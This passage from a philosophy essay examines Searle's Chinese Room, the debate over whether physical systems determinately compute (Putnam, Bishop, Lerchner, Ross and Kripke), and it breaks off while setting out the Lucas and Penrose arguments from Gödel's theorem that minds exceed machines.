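Searle answers that light and syntax aren't analogous. The theory of electromagnetism is about physical causes "right down to the ground", while the 0s and 1s of a program have no physical powers as symbols, except the power to cause the next step when the machine is running. So scientists have no further powers of the symbols to discover. If his critics reply that the hardware has physical powers, Searle agrees, but points out that strong AI treats the hardware as irrelevant.

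Searle is right about programs in the abstract. As Dennett points out, a program on a shelf can't even do simple addition. But computationalists are talking about running programs, which are physical processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers makes the point with a parody. Recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so implementing a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. People do make cakes by following recipes, so the argument must contain a mistake. Its first premise is true of written recipes, but its conclusion is about the process of following them. Searle's proof makes the same mistake if its first axiom is about programs as texts and its conclusion is about machines that run them.

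Searle could reply to the parody that cakes are crumbly because of the flour and butter, and that following the same steps with sand and glue won't produce a cake. Unlike a recipe, a program doesn't specify ingredients, so perhaps it leaves out what matters for having a mind. This is a good reply. The parody exposes a gap in Searle's proof, but it doesn't show that running a program is enough to make a mind.

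Still, Searle considers only two places where the relevant powers could be, in the abstract symbols or in a particular material. Chalmers suggests another in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, where he holds that a system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Whatever runs the adding program, for example, must have a state that combines with the mark in the current square to bring about the next mark and the next state. A brass machine and a clerk with a pencil are made of very different stuff, but they share this pattern of causes, and because of it they both turn 2 and 3 into 5. The pattern consists of physical events making other physical events happen, so it has causal powers, and they don't depend on the brass. (Searle later objected that computation exists only relative to an observer, which would make the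 pattern less objective than Chalmers thinks.)

Chalmers holds that the right pattern is sufficient for a mind. Dennett agrees that programming could give an object a mind, because it changes which of the object's states lead to which others. But he thinks it "empirically unlikely" that anything except a human brain could run the right sort of program.

Such patterns have effects, but it doesn't follow that meaning is one of them. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature because of how its parts affect one another, whether it uses a metal strip or a chip. John McCarthy, who invented the term "artificial intelligence", said that even thermostats have beliefs. Searle asked him which beliefs his own thermostat had, and McCarthy listed three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was just right. A reader can find this absurd and still accept that the pattern of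 causes in the thermostat controls the heating. The definition of "syntax" doesn't settle whether a much more complicated pattern could produce a belief.

### Storms, pizza and sums

In 1980 Searle said that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. In 1990 he added that nobody can digest a pizza by running a program that simulates digestion, and nobody expects to get wet in a pool of ping-pong balls that represent water molecules. Harnad (2012) argues in *The causal topography of cognition* that a computer can simulate a furnace's causal structure but can't implement it, because heating isn't a computational property. He thinks the same is true of cognition.

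They are right about storms, stomachs and furnaces, but a simulated adding machine does produce sums. A storm needs water to wet anybody, and a simulation leaves the water out. An adding machine gets its results from the way its states lead to one another, which a good simulation preserves. So we can ask of any capacity whether it would survive a change of material if the pattern of causes stayed the same. Sorting names alphabetically would survive, and so would playing chess, since a person can lose a real game of chess to a simulated player.

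Searle might object that adding machines don't really add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he and the philosopher Fred Dretske think people do the adding, using the machines as tools. Even if that's right, a simulated adding machine does whatever a brass one does, unlike a simulated storm, which doesn't do what a real storm does.

Whether simulated understanding is real, like a simulated sum, or not, like a simulated storm, probably depends on the kind of understanding. The ability to use and explain words is like a sum, since a child who learns long division from a simulated teacher has received a real explanation. Aboutness is harder to classify. A simulated robot in a simulated kitchen never meets a hamburger, so according to externalists its states aren't about hamburgers. But engineers could supply the missing connections by giving the program a real camera and real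 arms, whereas no such equipment would make a simulated storm wet. Nobody knows whether simulated conscious grasp would be real. Experience may depend on the brain's material as wetness depends on water, and if so, Searle's comparison with a storm is right about this kind of understanding.

Searle thinks the storm is obviously the right comparison, because the mind is as biological as digestion. He accuses his opponents of a kind of dualism, since they treat the mind as independent of any particular physical system. But someone who thinks that a mind is a pattern of physical causes isn't a dualist. And the fact that brains do something biologically doesn't show that only biology can do it, since multiplying in your head is a biological process and a pocket calculator gets the same answers.

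### Powers equivalent to the brain's

As Searle says, the premise that brains cause minds comes from experience. His example is thirst. A peptide called angiotensin II makes certain neurons fire in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, and the firing makes the person thirsty. Nobody could have worked this out by thinking about the concept of thirst.

From this premise he concludes that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to the brain's. In 1980 Searle called an earlier version of this conclusion "a trivial consequence", and it is trivial. He compares it to the claim that an electric motor can drive a car as fast as a petrol engine only if its power output is at least as great. The motor needn't burn anything. Likewise, "equivalent" powers are just powers sufficient to cause a mind, so the conclusion is only that whatever causes minds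 must be able to cause them, which can't rule out computers. Hume made the same complaint of triviality about people who explained God's power by saying that his will is connected with every effect.

Searle excludes them by inferring from conclusion 1 that running a program doesn't give a machine the necessary powers. But his conclusions about artificial and human brains are about what produces minds, so he needs conclusion 1 to be a causal claim. The conceptual truth about syntax supports at most the constitutive claim. For example, we can know that pressing a button isn't a chime without knowing anything about what makes doorbells ring.

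Searle can't mean that an artificial mind would need all the brain's powers, so Churchland and Churchland assume that he means only those relevant to intelligence. They point out that the brain can also smell bad when rotting and harbour slow viruses such as kuru, and they say that requiring all its powers would be like requiring an artificial flying device to lay eggs. They call the question of which powers are relevant to intelligence "an empirical matter, to be tried and tested".

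Observing healthy brains can't show which of their features matter for understanding, because the brain's chemistry, wiring and patterns of firing have all been present together in every person who understands anything. Searle emphasises how specific the anatomy and physiology are. Pinker locates the brain's powers in its patterns of interconnection, and the philosopher Margaret Boden thinks the information that the biochemistry carries is what matters for psychology. All three views fit what people have observed in healthy brains.

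To decide between them, someone has to find or build cases that have some of these features without the others. In dreamless sleep a brain keeps its material and nearly all its wiring, but its activity changes and the sleeper can't follow what anyone says. So the material alone isn't enough. But the balance of some chemicals in the brain changes too, so sleep isn't a clean test of whether the pattern of activity is what matters.

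The Churchlands describe an attempt to change the material instead. At the California Institute of Technology, Carver Mead and his colleagues built an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea, the part of the inner ear that turns sound into nerve signals. They based the circuits on a cat's retina and a barn owl's cochlea. The chips contain no neurochemicals, but they respond to real light and sound, and the Churchlands report that their output is "dramatically similar" to that of the organs. This is good evidence that what these organs do doesn't require biochemistry. It is much weaker evidence about understanding, and the Churchlands accept that the artificial retina doesn't see anything. Mead's chips were also analogue circuits rather than computers running a program, so they don't show what a program could do.

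Even Searle's example doesn't show that the chemistry matters in itself. On his account, angiotensin II causes thirst by making certain neurons fire, which gives no reason to expect less thirst if an electrode made the same neurons fire in the same way. He also allows that, for all anyone knows, a silicon machine could think, so he doesn't claim that experience has shown neurons to be necessary. Experience therefore hasn't ruled out that what matters is the pattern in which brain states cause one another, which a computer might share. Searle's only reason for ruling that out is the premise about syntax.

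## Whether physical facts settle what a machine computes

Searle's deduction assumes that a machine running a program at least has syntax. He later doubted even this, and several philosophers now argue that no physical fact makes a machine run one program rather than another. On their view, a machine computes something only relative to somebody's description of it. Understanding doesn't seem to depend on descriptions, since a woman who understands Chinese understands it however anyone describes her neurons. If both claims are true, understanding can't consist in running a program. This argument is constitutive, so it might succeed where Clarke's failed.

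### One gate, two functions

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, illustrate the argument with a logic gate, an electronic part that turns two input voltages into one output voltage. Their gate puts out 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The last two columns give the same four rows as 1s and 0s, under two conventions:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means 1 | If 0 V means 1 |
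|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The gate outputs 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means 1 and 0 volts means 0, it computes the logical function AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the meanings are swapped, the same gate computes OR, because the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Similarly, the adding machine's seven rules computed either the sum or the sum plus one, depending on how people read the strokes.

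Bishop and Nasuto conclude that what a system computes always depends partly on a mapping that an observer chooses. They're right that this choice determines whether we call the gate "AND" or "OR", but the voltages limit the choice more than the example suggests. There are sixteen possible functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. An observer who uses the same convention for all three wires can read this gate as only two of them. If she chooses a convention for each wire separately, her 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 labellings give eight different functions. None of the eight is "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, so she would need a different gate to compute it. Bishop and Nasuto accept in a note that the choice narrows as systems become more complex, though they say it never disappears.

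### Rocks and walls that run programs

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam did much to popularize computationalism in the 1960s. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he tried to show that it was empty. He claimed that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". A finite automaton is a machine described only by its states and the rules for moving between them. An open system is one affected by its surroundings, such as a rock in a field.

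Suppose the rock lies in the sun for four minutes. Light and gravity keep reaching it from things that move, so it is in a slightly different total state at each moment, and we can call its states in successive minutes r1 to r4. Now take an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. We can define "A" as "r1 or r3" and "B" as "r2 or r4", and the rock goes through A, B, A, B just as the automaton does. With other definitions it goes through the states of a machine with three states:

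| Minute | State of the rock | Two-state automaton | Three-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 | A | Q1 |
| 2 | r2 | B | Q2 |
| 3 | r3 | A | Q3 |
| 4 | r4 | B | Q1 |

Because the rock never repeats a state, its states can be matched to any automaton's sequence of states without contradiction. Putnam adds that each state of the rock, together with its surroundings, causes the next, so the sequence isn't a coincidence.

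The construction works only for automata without inputs, since a rock can't answer questions. Putnam argued that if a system with inputs and outputs had the right behaviour, it would also have the right internal organisation. In a passage that Bishop and Nasuto quote, he says that functionalism, if correct, "would imply behaviourism". Computationalists don't want this result, because they agree with Block that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies.

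Searle made a similar claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same formal structure as the program. A big enough wall, he said, would be running every program, including any that brains run. He thought that a stricter definition of computation could exclude walls, but that this wouldn't rescue computationalism, because in his view something is a symbol only if somebody treats it as one, and its physics alone can't make it one.

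### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's conditions for implementation are too weak. An automaton's rules specify what it would do in any of its states, however it got there. If a cloud had covered the sun in minute 2, the rock would have gone into some state other than r3, and Putnam's definitions don't assign that state to A or B. A real implementation has to go from A to B whenever it is in A, including in circumstances that never arise.

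Chalmers admits that this requirement doesn't exclude every odd case. Suppose the rock contains a clock that keeps ticking whatever the conditions around it, and a dial that someone could have set differently at the start. Together, the clock and the dial have a distinct state for every moment of every run that could have happened, so an interpreter could match them to any automaton without inputs.

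He therefore adds a requirement about structure. The configuration of a real program has parts, and each part needs a physical part of its own that affects the others as the rules specify. The adding machine shows how much this demands. A tape of eight squares is long enough for adding 2 and 3, and if each square can hold a stroke, a plus or nothing, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible tapes. The pencil can be at any of eight squares, and there are four working states, so the number of possible configurations is

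6,561 × 8 × 4 = 209,952.

The run that adds 2 and 3 passes through fourteen configurations before it stops. Someone could match these to fourteen successive states of a rock. But a brass adding machine would also continue correctly from any other configuration its rules cover, and its squares, pencil and working state are separate pieces of brass. There is no reason to expect a rock to have pieces that affect one another in this way.

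This is a good answer to the claim that everything runs every program, but it doesn't settle whether the gate computes AND or OR, because the gate has all the right transitions under both readings, including those that never occur.

### Bishop's pixies

The computer scientist Mark Bishop used Putnam's construction to argue against the claim that a machine could have experiences purely because of the program it runs. His argument, "Dancing with Pixies", is a reductio ad absurdum, which tries to refute the claim by drawing an absurd consequence from it. He sets it out in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* (Bishop, 2020).

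He begins with a machine that Turing described in 1950. Its one moving part clicks round through three positions, which we can again call Q1, Q2 and Q3. A car's milometer could do the same job if we read 000000 as Q1, 000001 as Q2, 000002 as Q3, 000003 as Q1 again, and so on. Turing also gave his machine a brake that holds it in place. The brake can be on or off at each tick, so there are 2ⁿ possible paths after *n* ticks. By the 266th tick there are more paths than atoms in the observable universe, so a milometer can't easily stand in for the whole machine.

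But suppose someone recorded when the brake was on. If it was on for the first tick and off after that, the machine went through Q1, Q1, Q2, Q3, Q1, Q2, and a milometer matches it as long as we read both 000000 and 000001 as Q1. Bishop applies the same reasoning to a robot that is supposed to be conscious. If we record everything its sensors receive for an hour, there is a single list of states that its program goes through for that input. A large enough milometer could match the list, and so could a rock. If going through those states makes the robot conscious, then the rock and every other open physical system are conscious too. Bishop takes this to be absurd and concludes that no machine is conscious purely because of its program.

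Chalmers can point out that the rock again lacks the unrealised transitions. Bishop replied in *Counterfactuals Can't Count* (2002) with a case in which two copies of the robot receive the same input for an hour, but an engineer has removed from one of them every connection that the input won't use. The same signals then pass through the same parts in both. It would be strange if one robot were in pain and the other felt nothing because of wires that carried no current. Chalmers has to accept something like this or say that the stripped robot feels pain too, which is a step towards saying the same of the rock.

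I think Bishop's objection has some force when applied to experience, since it's natural to suppose that how a person feels now depends on what is happening in her now.

Unrealised transitions do matter for understanding as an ability. An actor who has memorised his lines in French may say exactly what a Frenchwoman would say in the same conversation. She understands French and he doesn't, partly because she could have answered if the other person had said something else. Neither the rock nor the stripped robot has these unrealised transitions.

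Bishop presents the argument as one about sensation. To extend it to understanding, he needs the further premise that understanding has a felt part. He supports this premise by imagining a joke in Chinese, to which Searle in his room could hand out a suitable reply without ever getting the joke. He also quotes Harnad's remark that it "feels like something to know". The remark is true of conscious understanding, more or less by definition, but it doesn't show that a system must feel anything to explain a word correctly. People also still have beliefs about Paris while they are asleep.

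Although Bishop calls the argument a priori, two of its premises depend on observation. Putnam assumed that ordinary objects, as open systems, never in fact repeat a state, but he didn't claim this as a law of nature. Bishop rejects panpsychism, the view that everything has experiences, because scientific knowledge of the physical world has made it seem implausible. Both premises are reasonable, but the argument can't be more certain than they are.

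### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026) argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that computation depends on consciousness and so can't explain it. Physical quantities such as voltages vary continuously, while a program has a finite set of distinct states. Lerchner says that an "active, experiencing cognitive agent", which he calls the mapmaker, has to sort the continuous quantities into that finite set, as people sort sounds into the letters of an alphabet. If computation needs a mapmaker who already has experiences, then computation can't be what first gives anyone experiences.

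One of Lerchner's examples is a voltage that rises and falls over time. As Ma and Kanai (2026) report it in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, someone could read the voltage as Beethoven's Fifth, as the same music backwards and upside down, or as stock-market prices, and nothing in the voltage favours one reading. According to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, Lerchner holds that computation depends on concepts, concepts on consciousness, and consciousness on physics, and he means this to cover analogue and quantum machines as well as digital ones.

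Giving the machine a body doesn't help, in his view. In Bishop and Nasuto's summary of his reasoning about robots, a sensor turns light or pressure into a voltage, and a converter calibrated by an engineer turns the voltage into numbers. The program works only on those numbers, so it is as cut off from the world as Searle was in the robot's head. But the retina also turns light into electrical signals, and the rest of the brain works only on those. If a conversion at the edge of the system were enough to cut it off from the world, people would be cut off too. Lerchner would presumably say the difference is that an engineer decided which voltages count as which numbers. But the converter still gives different numbers for a hamburger and an empty plate when the engineer isn't there.

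Lerchner's conclusion is about experience, but it would extend to understanding, because he holds that concepts depend on consciousness, and a being without concepts presumably understands nothing. According to PPC Land, he takes concepts to be stable features that a being extracts from its own lived experience. Hume similarly held that ideas copy impressions, but he presented this as a generalisation about people and invited doubters to produce an exception. Even if all human beings get their concepts from experience, we can't tell by reflection that nothing could get them another way.

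### Mechanisms and their labels

Many philosophers who think that brains compute would say that Searle and Lerchner are attacking an old-fashioned idea of computation. These philosophers give mechanistic accounts, on which a system computes because of how its parts are organised and interact. In the best-known account, Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a computing mechanism manipulates its states according to rules that could apply in any suitable material. He identifies those states by what they do in the mechanism rather than by what they mean.

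Ma and Kanai use Piccinini's account of digits to answer Lerchner. Which voltages engineers call "0" or "1" is arbitrary, but the circuit responds the same way to 4.8 and 5.1 volts and differently to 0.2 volts, whatever the labels are. Similarly, the machinery that builds proteins in living cells adds the same component, glutamic acid, whether the instructions contain the triplet GAA or GAG. Biologists chose the letters, but they had to discover which triplets have the same effect, and cells were sorting them long before there were biologists. So sorting physical states into a finite set doesn't require an experiencing agent.

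Ma and Kanai separate three parts of describing a machine as computing. The first is naming its states. The second is deciding where the machine ends, which differences between its states to track and which ways of interfering with it to consider. The third is looking, given those decisions, for the level of detail at which its parts affect one another in the most orderly way. They grant that the names depend entirely on the observer, and that any theory on which the names matter to consciousness is false. They deny that the rest is equally arbitrary, because a way of dividing up the machine's states can be wrong about the machine in a way that names can't. Someone who divides a circuit's states badly will predict effects that don't occur when she changes a voltage.

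Ma and Kanai reply to the Beethoven example that a single rise and fall in voltage fits many interpretations because it is only one thing that the circuit did. A recording of the Fifth and a synthesiser may produce the same voltage for half an hour, but pressing a key changes what the synthesiser does next and has no effect on the recording. The synthesiser is a synthesiser because of the whole range of things it would do. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that this argument extends Chalmers's reply to Putnam.

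On this view, the gate itself has the property that its output is high only when both inputs are high. That is true under either convention, but whether the gate counts as "AND" or "OR" depends on which convention is used. Computationalists can say that understanding consists in this sort of organisation, without any 1s and 0s. Some philosophers would say that this is no longer a claim about computation, which they define as the manipulation of interpreted symbols. Ma and Kanai allow for this and don't mind if such readers give their view another name.

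The philosopher Oron Shagrir has described gates that can count as AND or OR without anyone swapping labels, which are a harder case for Ma and Kanai. Suppose a gate's voltages can be low, medium or high. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we group medium with low and call high 1, the gate computes AND. If we group medium with high, it computes OR, and high still means 1. Both groupings correctly predict what happens when someone changes an input, so neither is wrong in the way Ma and Kanai have in mind. They could answer that the three-way pattern is the real organisation and that each grouping leaves part of it out. This seems right for the gate. In a brain or a large computer, though, there may be no single level of detail that everybody has to accept, and Ma and Kanai admit that different measures can select different levels in the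 same system.

Bishop and Nasuto think the mechanistic accounts only improve our descriptions of a mechanism. Under Kaplan and Craver's rule, a computational model counts as an explanation only if its parts correspond to parts of the real mechanism. Bishop and Nasuto think this rule identifies good descriptions but doesn't show that the mechanism itself computes. Marcin Miłkowski suggests that natural selection settles what a mechanism in the brain is for. Bishop and Nasuto reply that selection favours mechanisms that help an animal survive, and that one such mechanism will fit several computational descriptions. The three-level gate supports this reply. If an animal survives because one of its cells works like the gate, its evolution need not settle whether that cell computes AND or OR.

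Scientists can also use computational models without claiming that the systems they model compute. A meteorologist can model a storm with equations without thinking that the storm solves them. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, whose writer also wrote *The Idealized Mind* (2025), accepts computational models of the brain as legitimate science but calls it problematic to say that neural systems literally compute. So the success of such models doesn't prove that thinking consists in computation.

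Against Kanai's view, Bishop and Nasuto argue that "the right causal organisation" is a type, which many different systems could share, and that types are abstract. Somebody still has to decide which systems belong to the type, so in their view the account still needs a mapmaker. But the same argument would make being a heart or being alive depend on a mapmaker, since these are types too. Someone had to decide what to count as a heart, but hearts pumped blood before anyone did. Bishop and Nasuto's own theory is that consciousness depends on metabolism, by which they mean an organism's continual production and repair of its own parts, and metabolism is also a type. They reply to a related worry that they identify each particular case of consciousness with a particular physical process, not one type with another. But they also allow that something non-biological could be conscious if it had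 the relevant dynamics, and they can't explain what "relevant" means without mentioning what the cases have in common.

Their better objection is that two systems with the same pattern of causes might differ in what they are made of and how they keep themselves going, and that these differences matter. An animal has a stake in what happens to it because it will die if it fails to maintain itself, whereas a computer with the same pattern of causes has no such stake. They may be right, but this is a claim about what minds need, and the gate example does not support it.

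### Plus, quus and Ross's argument

The American philosopher James Ross started from the same observation about physical systems. In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), he argued that a physical process never settles exactly which function it carries out, but that some thinking does, as when a person adds two numbers or draws a valid conclusion. He concluded that this kind of thinking can't be wholly physical.

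Ross drew on a puzzle from Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. When someone asks her for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, in all other cases

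If she had meant quus, she should have answered 5. All her sums before today fit quus as well as they fit plus, so the sceptic asks what fact about her shows that she meant plus. The sceptic agrees that quus is a silly function, but still asks what makes it the wrong one.

The same question arises for a machine. Writing 68 + 57 in tallies takes 68 strokes, a plus and 57 more strokes, or 126 squares. An adding machine with room for only 120 squares can't begin the sum. Its actual behaviour fits addition no better than it fits a function that agrees with addition for small numbers and gives no answer for large ones, although we say that the machine adds and has run out of tape. Ross thinks that this is true of every physical process, because each is finite and addition covers infinitely many cases.

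Someone who accepts Chalmers's reply to Putnam will want to look inside the machine. To compute quus, it would need some way of checking whether either number reaches 57, and none of the seven rules does that. So we can rule out quus by examining the mechanism, without testing a large sum, which we couldn't do from a list of past answers alone. But examining the mechanism doesn't rule out every rival to addition. Kripke points out that actual machines melt, wear out and slip. We ignore such events as breakdowns when we say what a machine would do with larger numbers, and he asks what makes them breakdowns rather than part of the function the machine computes. The natural answer is that its designer meant it to add, but then we are relying on a mind to settle what the machine computes.

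The most common reply to Ross is that his argument applies equally to brains. A person who did one sum every second for eighty years would get through about 2.5 billion, while addition covers infinitely many, and her neurons are as finite as the machine's gears. She also makes mistakes, and we can ask what makes them mistakes rather than correct answers for some other function. Ross wouldn't regard this as an objection, since he already believes it about brains. But philosophers like Searle can't borrow his argument, because if it shows that computers don't think, it also shows that brains don't think by purely physical means.

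The reply becomes more damaging if we follow Kripke further, because his sceptic considers mental facts as well as physical ones. Suppose the woman remembers telling herself that to add is to count two heaps together. The sceptic can ask whether by "count" she meant counting, or something that agrees with counting only for heaps of fewer than 57. Whatever feeling or image she had was a single finite episode, and it didn't specify what to do in every case. If being finite prevents a physical process from being definitely addition, it's unclear how an immaterial process of hers avoids the same difficulty.

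Ross answers that we can't coherently deny that people really add and reason, because anyone who argues for the denial has to draw conclusions from premises, which is itself reasoning. This is a strong reason to believe that people add, but it leaves open what their adding consists in. Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, proposes that we count someone as meaning plus if her answers agree well enough with those of the people around her. A machine might qualify if that is all it takes. Otherwise, Ross still has to say what else is required and how he knows that nothing physical could have it.

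Ross's argument also concerns only thought that is completely determinate. A seven-year-old who can do sums, explain them with beads and correct her brother's mistakes understands addition fairly well. It seems too demanding to require that something in her also rule out every function that differs from addition only for numbers larger than anyone will ever write down. Ross would say that she rules them all out simply by adding. Someone who is less sure of this can accept everything he says about machines and still think a machine could understand addition as well as she does.

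### The process under the description

Searle, Lerchner and Ross each name a feature that minds have and that computation or physical processes lack, and infer that the one can't consist in the other. Hume's principle doesn't rule out this kind of inference, which he used himself to argue that desires have no location. If the arguments fail, it is because a premise is false or unproved. The weak premises so far are that only an experiencing agent can sort states into a finite set, and that human thought settles on one function in a way that nothing physical could.

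Suppose, though, that all the premises are true. Hume thought that desires could still have causes in the body, and similarly, a gate still carries a current even if nothing in it makes it an AND gate. Relabeling every wire in a computer changes the right description of what it computes, but the screen still shows the same words. So whether the physical process we describe as running a program produces understanding doesn't depend on how we describe it. Even Ross's conclusion leaves this question open. If thinking isn't a physical process, brains may still be needed to produce it, as the effects of wine suggest, and only experience could tell us whether other physical things can produce it too.

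Some of the critics agree with at least part of this. Lerchner says that his argument doesn't depend on minds being biological, and that any conscious artificial system would be conscious because of its physical constitution. Ron Chrisley, a philosopher whose challenge Bishop and Nasuto discuss, compares computation to a McLaren racing car. Driving a McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix, since the driver also needs skill, a good pit crew and some luck, but a driver can still win in one, and the car can contribute to the win. Similarly, computation might not be sufficient for consciousness but might still be an essential part of something that is sufficient.

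Bishop and Nasuto answer that when a process helps to make something conscious, only the physical events contribute, not the computational description, just as the physical car helps to win a race and the name "McLaren" doesn't. If so, showing that computation is only a description doesn't show that the events in a computer don't produce understanding, just as showing that "McLaren" is only a name doesn't show that the car is slow. The critics would need some other reason to think that those events are the wrong kind to produce understanding.

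Bishop and Nasuto argue that understanding depends on metabolism, and part of their case is empirical. Nasuto and his colleagues grew a network of rat neurons on a plate of electrodes and used it to control a small robot. The neurons were alive and active, receiving signals from the robot's sensors and sending commands back. According to Bishop and Nasuto, the system showed no sign of understanding or of acting for itself, because the neurons had lost the body and the metabolism that normally give their activity its point. The experiment is some evidence that live neurons aren't enough by themselves. It doesn't show that metabolism was the missing ingredient, because the culture also lacked the organisation of a rat's brain and anything like a rat's upbringing. An opponent could say that it lacked the right pattern of connections.

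Bishop and Nasuto also cite a mathematical result. The biologist Robert Rosen argued that the activity of a whole living thing produces every one of its components, and his student Aloisius Louie developed a proof that a system has this closed organisation either completely or not at all. Bishop and Nasuto infer that nobody could achieve it by adding more and more parts to a machine. But a proof about closed organisation can't show that understanding requires it. That would require comparing systems that have it with systems that don't. Bishop and Nasuto also describe *Stentor*, a single-celled pond creature that contracts when jolted and learns to ignore repeated jolts by chemically altering its own receptors. It has no nervous system, so this is good evidence that living things can learn without neurons. To show that only living things can learn, they would also need evidence about machines.

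## Mathematical proofs that minds exceed machines

Searle allows that the man in the room can answer as well as any Chinese speaker and denies only that he understands. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue more boldly that people can give some answers that no machine can. They rely on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If they are right, running a program can't even give a machine all of a person's mathematical abilities, and we can know this without testing any machines.

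### A sentence about its own proofs

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. A machine can apply the rules, because they respond only to the form of the symbols. The standard example is Peano arithmetic. If S(*x*) is the number after *x*, two of its axioms are:

- *x* + 0 = *x*
- *x* + S(*y*) = S(*x* + *y*)

These are enough to show that 2 + 1 = 3, because 2 + 1 is 2 + S(0), which is S(2 + 0), which is S(2), or 3. A system proves a statement if the statement follows from its axioms by its rules. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

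Gödel found a way to number formulas and proofs, which turns statements about what a system can prove into statements about numbers. For any formal system F that is strong enough for simple arithmetic, he could then construct an arithmetical sentence, G(F), for which the following holds:

G(F) is true if and only if F does not prove G(F).

If F proved G(F), it would also prove that it proves G(F), because checking a proof is mechanical and F is strong enough to do it. But then F would have proved the negation of G(F) as well, so it would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, it doesn't prove G(F), so G(F) is true.

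F can formalize this reasoning too, and so prove the conditional "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which it can't do if it is consistent. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem. A stronger system can often prove that the weaker one is consistent. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner 2018) describes a hierarchy in which each system proves a truth that the one before it can't. Second-order arithmetic proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, third-order arithmetic proves the same of second-order arithmetic, and so on.

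### Lucas's game

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that the theorem refutes mechanism, the view that a machine could be a complete model of a mind. His argument has five steps:

1. A machine that follows definite rules corresponds to a formal system F. The arithmetical statements it can produce as true are those that F proves.
2. If F is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, F doesn't prove G(F), so the machine can't produce it.
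3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine can't.
5. The same is true of any other machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

An engineer could build a second machine with G(F) as an extra axiom, but this machine would correspond to a different system with its own Gödel sentence. She could also program a machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever. Lucas points out that some finite rule would have to generate them, so a person could apply Gödel's method to the enlarged system as a whole.

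Turing had objected in 1950 that outdoing one machine is only a "petty triumph", since nobody can outdo all machines at once. Lucas answers that he doesn't have to. He compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist specifies any machine she likes, and Lucas looks for something a mind can do that it can't. If he can win against every machine she names, none of them is equivalent to his mind.

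This is a good answer to Turing, but Lucas can win a round only if he can take step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that if F is consistent, G(F) is true. To know that G(F) is true, Lucas also has to know that F is consistent, and he admits that there is "no absolute proof" of this. Hilary Putnam had raised the problem in 1960, in reply to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. A person who studies a complicated machine can prove that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but the machine can prove this too. She outdoes the machine only if she can also prove that it is consistent.

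Koellner uses the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, to show how hard it can be to tell whether a system is consistent. Suppose someone adds the hypothesis to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If the hypothesis is false, some finite calculation would reveal it, and since Peano arithmetic can do any such calculation, the new system would contradict itself. If the hypothesis is true, the system is consistent. So anyone who could tell whether the system is consistent could settle the hypothesis, which nobody had done when Koellner wrote, despite the Clay Institute's million-dollar prize.

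Lucas could reply that he is talking about what an ideal mathematician could do. But someone who can tell whether any given formal system is consistent can already do something that no machine can. If Lucas assumes that the ideal mathematician has this ability, he assumes what he set out to prove.

It is also not certain that people's own reasoning is consistent. According to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022), Turing suggested that the obvious way round Gödel's theorem is to give up hope of consistency. If a mathematician's beliefs contain a contradiction, a machine that matches them will contain it too, and the theorem doesn't apply to inconsistent systems. A defender of Lucas may reply that people's contradictions are slips, which they correct when someone points them out. That is often true, but it is a claim about how people behave, which Gödel's proof doesn't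 establish.

### Penrose on mathematical understanding

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). As Bishop reports, Penrose thinks that understanding may look like a simple, common-sense quality but must be something non-computational. Most of his argument concerns soundness, where a system is sound if it proves only truths:

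1. Suppose mathematicians find out what is true by using an algorithm, which corresponds to a formal system F.
2. If they could know that F is sound, they would know that it is consistent, and so that G(F) is true.
3. F doesn't prove G(F), so they would know something that F can't give them, and F wouldn't be the whole of their method.
4. So if mathematicians do use an algorithm, they can't know that it is sound.
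5. But they can see that their axioms are true and their rules valid, so they could know that their algorithm was sound.
6. So they don't use an algorithm, and mathematical understanding is not computable.

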